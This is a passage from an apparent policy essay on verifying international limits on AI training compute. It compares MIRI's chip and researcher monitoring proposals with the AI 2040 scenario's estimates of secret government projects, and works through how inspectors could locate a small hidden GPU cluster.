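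MIRI could reply that one small site doesn't threaten the aim of the agreement. A cluster of 100 H100s needs about 117 days to reach the draft's prohibited level of 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. That much computing would take 100 H100s roughly 470 days, and much newer models needed far more of it. A site of this size can't keep up with large companies that are free to train.

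A small cluster could still be useful for research. MIRI cites early work which found that researchers developed and tested about two-thirds of recent improvements in AI algorithms and engineering with less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. A similar share needed fewer than 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring starts. MIRI concludes that even thoroughly enforced limits on chips would block only about a third of this kind of progress. One of its many caveats is that a technique tested on a small model may not work on a large one, so someone still has to try it at scale.

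A single small site is a bigger problem for a long agreement than for a short one, because each improvement found there would make every hidden chip more useful.

MIRI proposes monitoring researchers as well as buildings. It guesses that if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate. Inspectors could track 500 people far more easily than 300,000 buildings, for instance by placing auditors in the companies that employ them. But MIRI says it has not yet settled on how to define restricted research or verify that people have stopped doing it. It also expects verification to become harder once AI systems can do the research themselves.

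Under the same guess, progress slows from a factor of three a year to about 1.44 (the cube root of three). After allowing for worn-out chips, hidden capacity would then be worth about 3.7 times its original amount after five years, compared with 143 times without the restrictions. It would still be growing, but slowly enough to give inspectors time to keep looking.

### AI 2040 and secret government projects

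*AI 2040: Plan A* leads to a different view of small sites. It is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed accounts of how AI might develop. It describes what the group thinks governments should do, and is not a forecast. In the scenario, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The team estimates that a competent Chinese effort, started a year before the deal and facing competent American enforcement, could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The team has 80 percent confidence in that range.

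The upper end of that range is fourteen times the lower end. The team explains that many of its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing the scenario, and that they remain substantially uncertain. They think further research could greatly improve the estimate.

The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, which makes the range 200,000 to 2.8 million. Most of that range is above MIRI's guess of 10,000 to 500,000, largely because the scenario assumes a much larger world total. As shares of their world totals, the two ranges are close.

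Chips that are already dispersed matter less under AI 2040's plan than under MIRI's stricter one. AI 2040 lets monitored projects keep adding chips, so a secret project with a fixed supply falls further behind each year. A site with 100 H100s would have one two-millionth of the world's capacity. MIRI's plan caps training at 10^24 operations for everyone, so a hidden site that passes the cap has done more than anyone else legally can.

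But this argument is about who is ahead. It does little to address the worry that somebody could run a dangerous model on a small cluster, because the harm wouldn't depend on how many chips everyone else had.

Estimates of secret government projects are also of little use for judging a private owner with a few racks. A government can instruct its own utilities not to cooperate, which a private owner usually can't do. But foreign intelligence agencies watch governments closely and have no reason to watch most businesses.

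### Finding a single small site

An inspector looking for a sub-megawatt cluster needs a reason to choose one building over another, because random visits are very unlikely to find it. If inspectors visit 1,000 of 300,000 candidate buildings at random each year, each cluster has a 0.33 percent chance of a visit that year. If the country has ten clusters, the inspectors have about a 3 percent chance of visiting at least one.

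A sales record, a customs file or a report from a former employee can narrow the list of candidate buildings. Suppose a chip register shows that a company bought 100 H100s and never declared where they are, and that the company owns or rents 20 buildings. The odds that a given one of them contains the cluster are then 1 to 19, compared with 1 to 30,000 for a random candidate. If an electricity test multiplies those odds by 95, a building it flags is five times as likely to contain the cluster as not. The same test produced 3,000 false alarms when applied to the whole country.

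Even a test with many false alarms is useful when there are few buildings to check. Suppose a search for steady electrical loads catches 95 percent of clusters but wrongly flags a third of ordinary candidates, which is closer to what meter data can do at 100 kW. The search would leave about 100,000 candidates out of 300,000 buildings, but it would narrow the company's 20 buildings to the right one and about six others.

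Inspectors could visit all seven in less than two weeks. Once inside, they can see whether a room contains AI servers and count them, which no sensor outside the building can do. The agreement would have to give them the right to enter ordinary commercial premises often and on that kind of evidence, since most of the buildings they visit would contain nothing prohibited.
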